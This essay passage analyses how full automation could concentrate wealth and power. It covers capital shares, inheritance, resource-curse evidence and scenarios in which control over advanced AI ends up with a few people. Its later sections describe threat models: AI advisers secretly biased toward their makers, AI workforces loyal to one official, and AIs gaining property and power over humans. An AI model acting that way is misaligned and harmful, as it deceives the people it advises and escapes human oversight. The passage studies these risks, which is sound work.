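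Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when one becomes cheaper. If each is paid what its last unit adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K/L)^r.

Accumulating capital shrinks capital's share of income when σ is below 1, because r is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1, because r is then positive. The table shows how an initial capital share of 40% changes after capital per worker has multiplied.

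| Elasticity (σ) | 4 times the capital | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 14% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 57% | 87% | 98.5% |

In the bottom row, the capital share keeps approaching 100% as long as capital per worker keeps growing, which is what Trammell and Patel mean when they say they expect the share to tend to one.

The actual capital share did not shrink as it does in the top row, because new technology made each worker more productive while capital accumulated. L should reflect workers' productivity as well as their number, and by that measure L and capital grew roughly together.

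Trammell and Patel have good evidence that capital and labour have been complements. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, strongly supports this for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which would make little sense if machines could already replace it.

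Full automation would change the elasticity. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, but nobody would need them to. Robots could build more robots, and the additional robots would not sit idle for lack of human operators.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the table's bottom row, when capital per worker rises 100-fold, output rises about 21-fold and the wage 4.6-fold. Wages are at risk when machines can substitute almost perfectly for workers, because a worker can then charge no more than a machine costs for the same work. If software does a bookkeeper's job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a bookkeeper $30.

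### Shares and owners in 2026

The US labour share had already fallen to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since official records began in 1947 and down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, projects that 2026 will be the first full year below half since 1929.

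Much of the fall in workers' share came too early to be the beginning of the future Trammell and Patel describe. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, well before chatbots. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline reflects automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income (*American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, International Business Times, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers.

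The figures on ownership are clearer. Barr (2026), *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, reports that the poorest half of American households hold less than 3% of all wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59% and the richest thousandth hold 15%. Stock ownership is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of households owned 54% of publicly traded stock and the poorest half owned 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned none.

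The poorer half also tend to own assets that may gain little from an AI boom. About half their wealth is in property, usually the home they live in, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Much of its price comes from being close to other people and their jobs. If those jobs disappear, a house outside Kansas City might not gain any value from the boom.

Private markets narrow ownership further. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. Many young AI companies do most of their growing before the public can buy their shares. Small savers can sometimes get a stake indirectly, since public companies such as Microsoft invest in private ones. But private firms depend heavily on technology that outsiders find hard to value, so large investors who can afford to inspect it have an advantage. Trammell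 and Patel allow that better AI analysts might reduce this advantage, but they doubt that it would disappear.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for stocks. If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini for income would rise towards those for wealth and stocks. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

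Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that the harm from AI depends heavily on the economy it arrives in. Had it arrived in 1950s America, with its progressive taxes and much more equal wealth, the harm would probably have been limited. Instead, it is arriving when wealth is more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century.

### Two families

Suppose two families, the Linds and the Costas, each own $1 million in shares on the day full automation arrives. They can no longer earn wages, and their shares return 10% a year after inflation. The Linds reinvest 90% of their income and the Costas reinvest 50%, and both families spend the rest.

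The Linds' fortune therefore grows at 9% a year and the Costas' at 5%. With continuous compounding, after a century the Linds have $1 million × e^9, or about $8.1 billion, and the Costas have $1 million × e^5, or about $148 million. The Linds are then e^4, or about 55, times as rich as the Costas.

The economist Tom Holden objected to Trammell and Patel that inequality of consumption is what matters, and the gap in what the two families spend is much smaller. The Linds then spend about $81 million a year and the Costas $7.4 million, a ratio of 11. For the first forty years the Linds live on less than the Costas, so the people who set up the fortune get little out of it compared with their grandchildren.

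The Costas are not poor either, since their wealth has grown 148-fold. A third family that started with no shares would have nothing after a century, because it would have no 10% return to reinvest.

If private markets gave the Linds a 12% return while the Costas still earned 10%, the Linds would end up about 330 times as rich. Returns do differ like this today, because people with large fortunes can hire better managers and make investments that are closed to people with small ones. When labour still limits production, the Linds' saving would gradually lower the return on capital and raise other people's wages, but full automation removes that correction.

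It also reduces turnover among the rich. New companies now take business from old ones, and their founders and early employees can become rich without inheriting much. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody already owns. They think most of the world would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most, took well-judged risks and could bind their heirs to do the same.

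### Inheritance

Parents now help their children earn more in many ways, including through schooling, contacts and work habits. These advantages would bring in little income if nobody needed to hire the children. In Trammell and Patel's model, a child's economic position would depend on how much wealth the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on.

Whether the wealth reaches later generations would also depend on when its owners pass it on. If people live to 150 and keep their wealth until they die, their children could be poor for a century before becoming very rich. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that there would be inheritances at all, since he expects such an advanced society to have cured ageing. That would benefit those alive at the time, but later generations could no longer count on inheriting and would need gifts from the living.

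Fortunes have usually broken up eventually because an heir spent the money. Trammell and Patel think such a "splurge" would be almost impossible to recover from after full automation. A gambler's daughter who inherits nothing can now train as a nurse, but if nobody hires human workers, she and her descendants will have no way to earn the money back.

Richer families could protect their wealth with trusts, which already let people leave money to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. A reliable AI trustee might enforce the founder's instructions more strictly than any lawyer. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but one earning 40% would still grow by about 35%.

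Dividing an estate among many children would reduce the gap somewhat. If the Linds had three children each for four generations and the Costas had two, there would be 81 Lind heirs and 16 Costa heirs. Each Lind would then be about 11 times as rich as each Costa instead of 55 times.

Spending and gifts do less to prevent concentrated ownership than they seem to, because ownership can become concentrated even if most rich families don't hoard their wealth. If nine families are like the Costas and one is like the Linds, the one like the Linds owns 86% of the ten families' combined wealth after a century. Only a very large gift by that family would make ownership much less concentrated, and whether such gifts are likely depends on what people who control great wealth would want.

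### The end of catching up

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries need new technology to grow, but poor ones have plenty of workers who become much more productive when they get modern equipment and methods. Companies open garment factories in Dhaka, for example, because people there will work for less than people in Milan.

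Under full automation, an investor would have no such reason to choose Dhaka. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect this catch-up growth to slow or end. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its starting capital per person. If one country starts with twenty times as much capital per person as another and both grow at the same rate, it will still have twenty times as much generations later.

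Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states, despite the shortage of workers there, because energy is plentiful. But owners of natural resources receive only around 5% of world income, and foreigners own a large share of the resources in poor countries, including about half in South Africa. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well on Earth, their share of world income might not exceed 5% for a long time.

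This may be the most serious consequence for later generations, since a large and growing share of the world's children are born in poor countries. In the model, those countries could still become much richer. If their capital grew at 5% a year for a century, it would multiply 148-fold, as the Costas' did. But if foreigners owned most of a country's machines, much of that growth would go to them.

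### How far could labour's share fall?

The most contestable step in Trammell and Patel's economic argument is the one from a rising capital share to a share of 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute machines for people and could greatly raise the capital share. But labour's share would fall to zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever.

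Perfect substitution means an infinite elasticity, and an elasticity can be well above 1 and still be far from infinite. Capital can accumulate without limit only if the return on the next machine always covers depreciation and rewards savers for waiting, no matter how many machines already exist. Albrecht suggests that AI equipment might lose 30% of its value each year, mainly because better models replace it, and that savers might require another 3%. The next machine would then have to earn 33% a year for anyone to buy it. If land or energy ever becomes scarce enough to push the return below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

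But chips lose value quickly because the same money will soon buy better ones, so investors who replace them also get more computing power per dollar. Mowshowitz objects that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital substitutes for labour once it has already replaced labour. That is fair if we assume full automation from the start, but Albrecht is asking how an economy would get there, and people born during the transition might live their whole lives before full automation arrived.

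Whether capital's share of income settles at 80% or 100% could matter a great deal to later generations. Suppose it settles at 80% in an economy twenty times the size of today's, with the same number of workers. Wages would total four times today's national income, or nearly seven times what workers receive now if their present share is 60%. Inequality would be much greater than today, but an ordinary child could still grow up to earn a very good living.

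Albrecht also questions who would pay a tax on capital, which Trammell and Patel consider essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax. If a government taxes away half of the return, they need 8% before tax, and they will fund fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less equipment, which lowers their wages. Owners couldn't avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital to another country, but they could still avoid it by saving less and spending more.

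This is a good reason for caution while wages remain important, but a much weaker one at the point Trammell and Patel worry about, when there are hardly any wages left to reduce. Mowshowitz adds that in such a rich economy a very small tax could pay for a great deal. Trammell and Patel admit a different drawback for later generations, which is that when capital accumulation drives growth, less saving means slower growth. If a tax lowered the growth rate from 9% to 8%, the economy would be 63% smaller after a century than without the tax.

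### Work that people want from people

Some customers may always prefer a human priest, pianist or nanny, and Trammell and Patel's argument is compatible with that. If machines made everything else cheap and people had no good substitute for human services, a growing share of spending would go to those services, and labour's share of income could even rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It fails if most customers come to see a machine's version as good enough once it is plentiful.

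Even a small preference for human work could support high wages. If an economy twenty times the size of today's spent 5% of its income on services performed by people, workers would earn an amount equal to all of today's income, about two-thirds more than they earn now.

But someone has to pay for human services, and in the model most of the income goes to people who save it. A family that reinvests 90% of its income and spends half the rest on human services pays 5% of its income to workers. If it reinvests 98%, that share falls to 1%, and total wages in the same economy would be a third of what they are today. The high saving that makes a family rich over a century also reduces the share of its income that goes to workers. So human services could carry the gains to later generations, but only if the owners of capital spend enough of their income.

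### Cheap AI

Barr describes a future in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity and gives small firms and ordinary people abilities that once required an expensive education. In one experiment he cites, AI helped the weakest writers most. Children who own no shares in any company could have tutors and medical advice that the richest families cannot buy today.

He also gives reasons the market might become concentrated instead. Larger companies have more data and computing power, and AI can be used to develop better AI, so the leaders might extend their lead. Nordhaus's estimate supports the more optimistic scenario, since innovators have rarely kept their advantage for long. But Nordhaus's data come from a time when AI could not help a company improve its next product.

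Even fierce competition among AI companies might only move the income to other owners. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who traded the goods the trains carried, not to the railway companies. If AI becomes very cheap, owners of power stations, land and robot factories may do better than AI companies. Someone with neither property nor a wage would gain little from that shift.

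Lower prices let people buy more with whatever income they have. If the price of everything AI makes fell by 99%, $500 a month would buy as much of it as $50,000 buys now. Someone with no income would still have nothing to spend, and might need to pay for housing, which could become more expensive if robot factories compete for land. Falling prices therefore make it much cheaper to support later generations well, but people would still need a source of income.

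### Would property rights survive?

Trammell and Patel assume that the law will keep protecting very large fortunes, an assumption Mowshowitz considers the weakest part of their argument. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing a claim of ownership on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Governments have also confiscated property many times, and they might do so again if a few families came to own nearly everything.

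Mowshowitz also questions whether the owners would remain human. If AIs can hold property, the wealth of those that invest best and spend least would grow faster than any family's, for the same reason that the Linds' wealth outgrows the Costas'. The human share of wealth would then shrink towards zero, even if courts upheld every contract.

Although these objections make it less likely that the Linds' descendants will own the world, they don't make it more likely that everyone else's descendants will share in its wealth. If property rights fail, whoever has the power to seize the machines can decide who benefits, and by then workers would have lost the bargaining power that came from being needed. A democratic government might divide the wealth fairly, but it would have to decide to do so, and the optimistic record was meant as evidence that wealth would be shared without such a decision.

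### Born after the last wage

Present workers would lose a great deal from full automation, but many have time to prepare. They can save part of their salary, buy shares and pay off a mortgage, and some will have pensions invested in the stock market. Someone born twenty years after the last ordinary job disappears could not do any of this, and would have to rely on what other people decided to leave or give them.

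Digital minds would start at an even greater disadvantage. In Trammell and Patel's model they appear only as capital, so even if an AI could enjoy its earnings, those earnings would go to its owner.

Suppose there had been no council and no allowance, and that Ana's grandmother, the radiologist, had saved $50,000 by the time she lost her job in 2036. She invests it at 10%, and her family reinvests half the income each year. By 2100 it has grown to about $1.2 million. Divided among four grandchildren, it gives Ana an income of about $31,000, of which she reinvests half and spends about $15,000. The economy now produces $2 million per person, but on the invented figures used earlier, Ana lives on less than the average person does today, and far less than the $87,000 she could have expected in 2100 without advanced AI.

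If the family had reinvested 90% instead, Ana would have about $4 million and could spend $40,000 a year without saving any less. If her grandmother had spent the $50,000 on a boat, Ana would have nothing. Before 2036, her grandmother could at least have earned more by working a few extra night shifts.

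## How could control over advanced AI end up with a few people?

When AI took over Ana's grandmother's job in 2036, she lost her salary and her leverage. While hospitals needed radiologists, she could strike, quit or ask for a raise. Her taxes helped fund the government, so it had a reason to keep her healthy and employed. If enough people like her had refused to work or pay taxes, no council could have ruled them for long. Once machines did the work, the council could manage without people's labor or taxes.

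### Why rulers have needed the ruled

Governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and obey most laws without a police officer watching. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states provide much of what they do for citizens because of this dependence. A country that wants to compete economically needs workers who can read, so it builds schools. A government that wants a motivated army has reason to give ordinary people political rights. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education for reasons like these, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

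Dictators, too, need people to staff their security forces. In October 1989, about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Armed police and soldiers were waiting for them but did not shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open.

Being needed has never guaranteed people decent treatment. American plantation owners relied completely on the people they enslaved and controlled them with violence. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate and survive the consequences.

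Automation would weaken all of these ties. A strike does an employer little harm if AI can do the same work. If most tax revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, a government gains less from educating its citizens. It could also use armed drones in place of soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Cheap surveillance makes it easier to enforce laws that most people reject, and automating the tax office removes clerks who might delay carrying out an unjust order.

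Elections could continue, but they also depend on people. A defeated president leaves office because officials, judges and soldiers treat the result as binding. If machines do those jobs, whether the president leaves may depend largely on whose instructions the machines follow.

The ties may not all weaken at once. A country could automate its offices decades before its army, and its rulers would still have to keep soldiers and their families reasonably content.

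### Seizing institutions

Power is already very unequal. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, as Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, which researches what careers do the most good. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Under extreme power concentration, a very small number of people would make all the important decisions about the future.

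Hadshar describes three ways a few people could end up with control over advanced AI. A group could seize control of existing institutions, become so rich that institutions no longer constrained it, or benefit from damage to everyone else's ability to understand events and act together. These three ways could reinforce one another.

Seizing a government has always required accomplices. Most large undertakings also need many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone involved in such an effort can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because so many people would have to go along with them.

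An AI workforce loyal to one person could remove that obstacle. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems in armies and ministries are loyal to the law or to a particular official or company. Hadshar admits the possibility sounds far-fetched and expects militaries to be cautious, but she worries that a war or an arms race could rush them.

Even a successful seizure of power would give its leaders control of only one government. Other countries would still have their own armies and AI. To reach an extreme concentration of power, the group would need a further advantage, and wealth is the most obvious candidate.

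### Outgrowing everyone else

A company or country that kept growing faster than the rest of the world would eventually own nearly everything. Suppose a company starts with 1% of world income and its income grows by 50% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. It would earn as much as the rest of the world combined after about 12 years, and 99% of the total after about 24. A country that starts with 25% and grows by 10% a year would take about 17 years to reach half of world income and about 87 years to reach 99%.

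These figures are based on the strong assumption that nobody catches up. The company would need land, energy and minerals from other countries, and the sellers would grow richer too. Rivals would try to copy its technology, and its own government might tax it or break it up. Hadshar calls this route speculative but thinks a leader with exclusive access to the best AI might succeed. That leader might also be the first to reach resources in space, although it's unclear whether arriving first would let it keep others out.

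A more modest version of this scenario does not require a monopoly on world income. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, ministers would have strong reasons to please them and weaker reasons to please voters. Even if parliament kept sitting, the government would find it very hard to refuse these companies.

### Losing track of what is happening

Most people would lose from either development, so they have reason to stop it, but they can do so only if they notice in time and can organise. Hadshar thinks several things could prevent this. Companies and governments may develop AI in secret. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. Powerful groups could also use AI to lobby each legislator individually.

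Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three routes, and it's unclear how well AI persuasion works against people who are on their guard. This route probably wouldn't concentrate power by itself, but it matters because it could prevent the resistance that the other routes would normally provoke.

Hadshar's fictional scenario combines all three. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI projects under a secretive council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its computer systems. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but the council's economic models predict disaster if he does. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, most of which come from the merging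 companies, and are told that the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but don't need to.

Nobody in this story stages a coup, and many of the people involved sincerely want to beat China, but Apex's systems quietly favour Apex. Two other accounts argue that most people could lose control with even less scheming.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the ways people deliberately steer society, such as voting and boycotts, from the less visible influence they have by taking part in it. For example, a café sells coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and they have that money because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this unplanned influence matters because we have never lived without it.

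They argue, roughly, that AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one job after another. Firms that keep humans in charge would fall behind firms that don't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. As people contributed less, they would earn less and have less influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. Companies and ministries would still pursue profit and power, but serving human needs would no longer be the best way to get them.

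Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading even if it was ruining the people who held it.

The different parts of society may fail to correct one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for money, so they would lose their economic leverage over it and it would gain leverage over them. The companies would also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax.

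The outcome might not feel like a disaster if people become richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder version relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and languages can reach a wider audience than ever, but who have little power over the states they live in. In the severe version, people cannot afford land, energy or even food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

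If AI systems themselves ended up with power, no human would be in control, which would be a catastrophe even by the narrow definition. But for years or decades before that, the owners of AI companies and the officials who direct those companies could hold much more power than anyone else. A society could also remain at that stage if its AI stayed obedient.

The best objection is that people with good AI advisers would see their loss of power coming. If alignment works, anyone could ask whether a policy would leave them powerless in twenty years and get an honest answer. Knowing the answer may not help much, because a firm goes bankrupt if it is the only one that refuses to automate. But AI could make agreements easier to negotiate and check, so that firms or countries could hold back together. This might well work if ordinary people get capable and impartial advisers while they still have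 some bargaining power, but it would be too late once they have lost it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because data centres require reliable electricity, imported chips and planning permission, and a country with mass unemployment and failing institutions might provide none of these. Angry voters might also shut the data centres down. However, the objection applies mainly to a chaotic decline. In the milder version, people are getting richer, and it's much less obvious why anything would interrupt AI progress.

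### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on the incentives of powerful people and organisations. They start with the example of a large company where an AI system does a junior analyst's work better and faster for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. The company stops hiring graduates, later lays off its junior staff, and then replaces managers as the systems improve. Eventually only the top executives are left, and some boards may decide they can do without them too.

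States then face the same choice about citizens. Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Under full automation, people no longer bring in money. A government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers for their children. A country that taxes its AI companies heavily to support its citizens could also fall behind one that doesn't.

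Like Trammell and Patel, Drago and Laine expect newcomers to stop displacing the rich. They add that the rich now have trouble buying talent, since brilliant researchers often refuse to work on things that bore them. A rich investor could instead run more copies of an equally talented AI.

Pensioners are a problem for this theory. Most of them have stopped working, and they cost the state a great deal in pensions and health care, but democratic governments usually treat them well because they vote. Votes might protect everyone else in the same way. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs, including their own children, and that these people expect to be old one day. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost everyone lived on state support without working.

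Drago and Laine name two other reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: liberal ideas spread, and richer countries could afford to help. AI should make helping even more affordable. In Ana's invented economy, which produces $2 million per person, a decent life at $30,000 costs 1.5% of income. So the theory gives good reason to expect people to lose bargaining power, but a weaker reason to expect them to become poor.

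A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* doubts that the situation it describes would be stable, because it seems to require AI that can do every job but isn't dangerous, controlled by several groups at about the same level. If AI kept improving, one group might pull far ahead, or everyone might lose control. This is a fair criticism of the curse as a long-term forecast. But the incentives Drago and Laine describe would already operate during the transition, and a group that pulled ahead would need ordinary people even less.

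### Does oil hinder democracy?

The intelligence curse takes its name from the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have poor and badly governed populations. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its income largely from such a resource instead of from taxes. Since no country has yet automated its economy, rentier states are the closest available evidence on how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' money.

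In an influential statistical test, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) examined whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a country's democracy score five years later. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, each scored from 0 to 10 for democracy. Ross allowed for each country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

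A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of the economy, scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and brings less money directly to the state.

Ross proposed several explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends them. They can buy support with jobs and subsidies, or spend more on the police. Growth based on oil may also not produce the educated, specialised workforce that tends to press for democracy. All of this could be true of a government funded by AI, which might also have police who never change sides.

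Comparing countries in this way is risky, since Kuwait differs from Denmark in much more than oil. Economists often deal with this by adding country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at different times. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800, used fixed effects, and found no resource curse. They also traced 53 countries that had relied on resources, and counted 45 that had benefited politically or been little affected and only eight that might have suffered.

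Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014). They point out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. They add that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries needed a comparison group. The oil producers among them became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

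Andersen and Ross agree that oil did little to block democracy before the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference was fivefold when they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers. They still found the effect after 1980 when they included fixed effects.

Their explanation is that, until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, giving rulers a huge income that did not depend on taxpayers.

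Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* draws on work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Oil has probably helped many autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but it clearly doesn't do so everywhere.

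The evidence is somewhat less worrying for established democracies, because much of it concerns dictatorships that failed to become democratic rather than democracies that collapsed. In Ross's model, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Britain and the United States found large amounts of oil without visible damage to their elections.

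The change in the 1970s is less reassuring for people who hope that governments will tax AI and share the proceeds. Private companies now receive most of the income from AI, much as Western oil companies once did from oil. If a government took most of that income, it could pay everyone generously, but it would also have money that doesn't depend on its citizens. Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that rulers become harder to remove when they have this kind of income.

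### Rich citizens without power

Oil states also show how differently rulers can treat people they don't need. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Each country had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor.

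In Oman, Sultan Qaboos rapidly expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the circle around President Teodoro Obiang kept the money, and most people stayed poor. Infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand.

Omanis were far better off, but citizens of neither country could vote the ruler out. Ana is in the same position as those Omanis, but much richer.

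Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare partly because they fear for their survival. Oman was fighting an armed rebellion in its Dhofar region when Qaboos took power in 1970, so he had good reason to win people over. An automated army would reduce that fear and so weaken one of an autocrat's main reasons to be generous.

Norway, the usual counterexample, is a poor guide to a country where nearly all income comes from machines. It has one of the world's highest standards of living, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, but it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. It also never depended on oil as heavily as countries like Kuwait, so it still needed its teachers, engineers and taxpayers. According to Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports were worth 13% of the Norwegian economy and 46% of Kuwait's.

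AI could weaken citizens more than oil has in other ways too. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI would keep improving. Oil states also need people to run ministries and guard palaces, even if some are foreigners, and AI could do that work.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years.

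Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest risks at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual, and an 11% chance with practical, affordable countermeasures. For competition between developers, the estimate fell from about 17% to 7%. The experts apparently think such countermeasures would do less to prevent concentrated power than to restrain competition, and one called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

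When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%. If everyone had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

The 18% chance of catastrophe covers more than a takeover by a council like Ana's. The category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and losses of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so experts could give a high probability while thinking mainly about inequality or monopoly profits. They were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The study is better evidence that people in the field take the problem seriously than of how likely it is.

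### How many hands hold AI now?

The supply chain for advanced AI depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. This gives these companies great influence, but it also spreads control across three countries. An American president who wanted to monopolise AI would still need Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

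Few companies can afford to compete in building the most advanced AI. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced plans to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Drago and Laine list five developers that had said they were trying to build AGI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some companies use unreleased models internally, so customers can't always tell how far ahead the leading developers are.

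In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) lists global scalability and importance to national security among the features that could set AI apart from earlier automation. Both could reduce the number of competitors. A company that can serve the whole world with copies of one model has a large advantage over local rivals, and a government that sees AI as a weapon may want to merge its country's AI projects, as in Hadshar's scenario.

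### What could keep power spread out

Competition still does much to keep control of advanced AI from ending up with a few people. As long as several companies sell similar models, customers whom one company overcharges or refuses can go to another. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this competition. The best are some months behind the leading closed models, so if a company raised its prices sharply, customers would move towards a slightly less advanced model that nobody can take away from them.

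A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI improves. Suppose one company automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast, roughly the speed-up MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for technology in general. By the time a rival six months behind reached the same point, the leader would have made progress that would have taken five years at the old rate. The rival could then speed up too, but it would remain behind by the same amount of progress.

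The argument therefore depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. The explosion might never happen, or it might end after a few months because further improvements become harder to find. The rival would then catch up before the leader had much time to exploit its advantage. Hadshar also suggests that more companies could reach the frontier if the computing power used to run models becomes more important than expensive training.

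Downloading a model doesn't give people the computing capacity to run it on the same scale as the company that made it. A small business might run ten copies while a leading laboratory runs millions. Open weights protect people from losing access to AI altogether, but they do much less to equalise power if computing capacity remains scarce.

Voters and courts are already in place to check concentrated power. Hadshar points out that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now. A senator, a newspaper owner and the head of a rival technology company would all lose influence to Apex AI, and they know how to resist. Their governments can regulate companies, break them up or force them to share access. But if AI progresses ten times as fast as before, forty years of change at the old rate would happen in the four years between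 elections, and a competition case can take even longer.

Defences against one group seizing power can help another group seize it. Hadshar warns that stricter government control of AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power, but could make it easier for officials. A body outside both groups, such as a court or legislature with access to equally good AI, would need to watch the officials.

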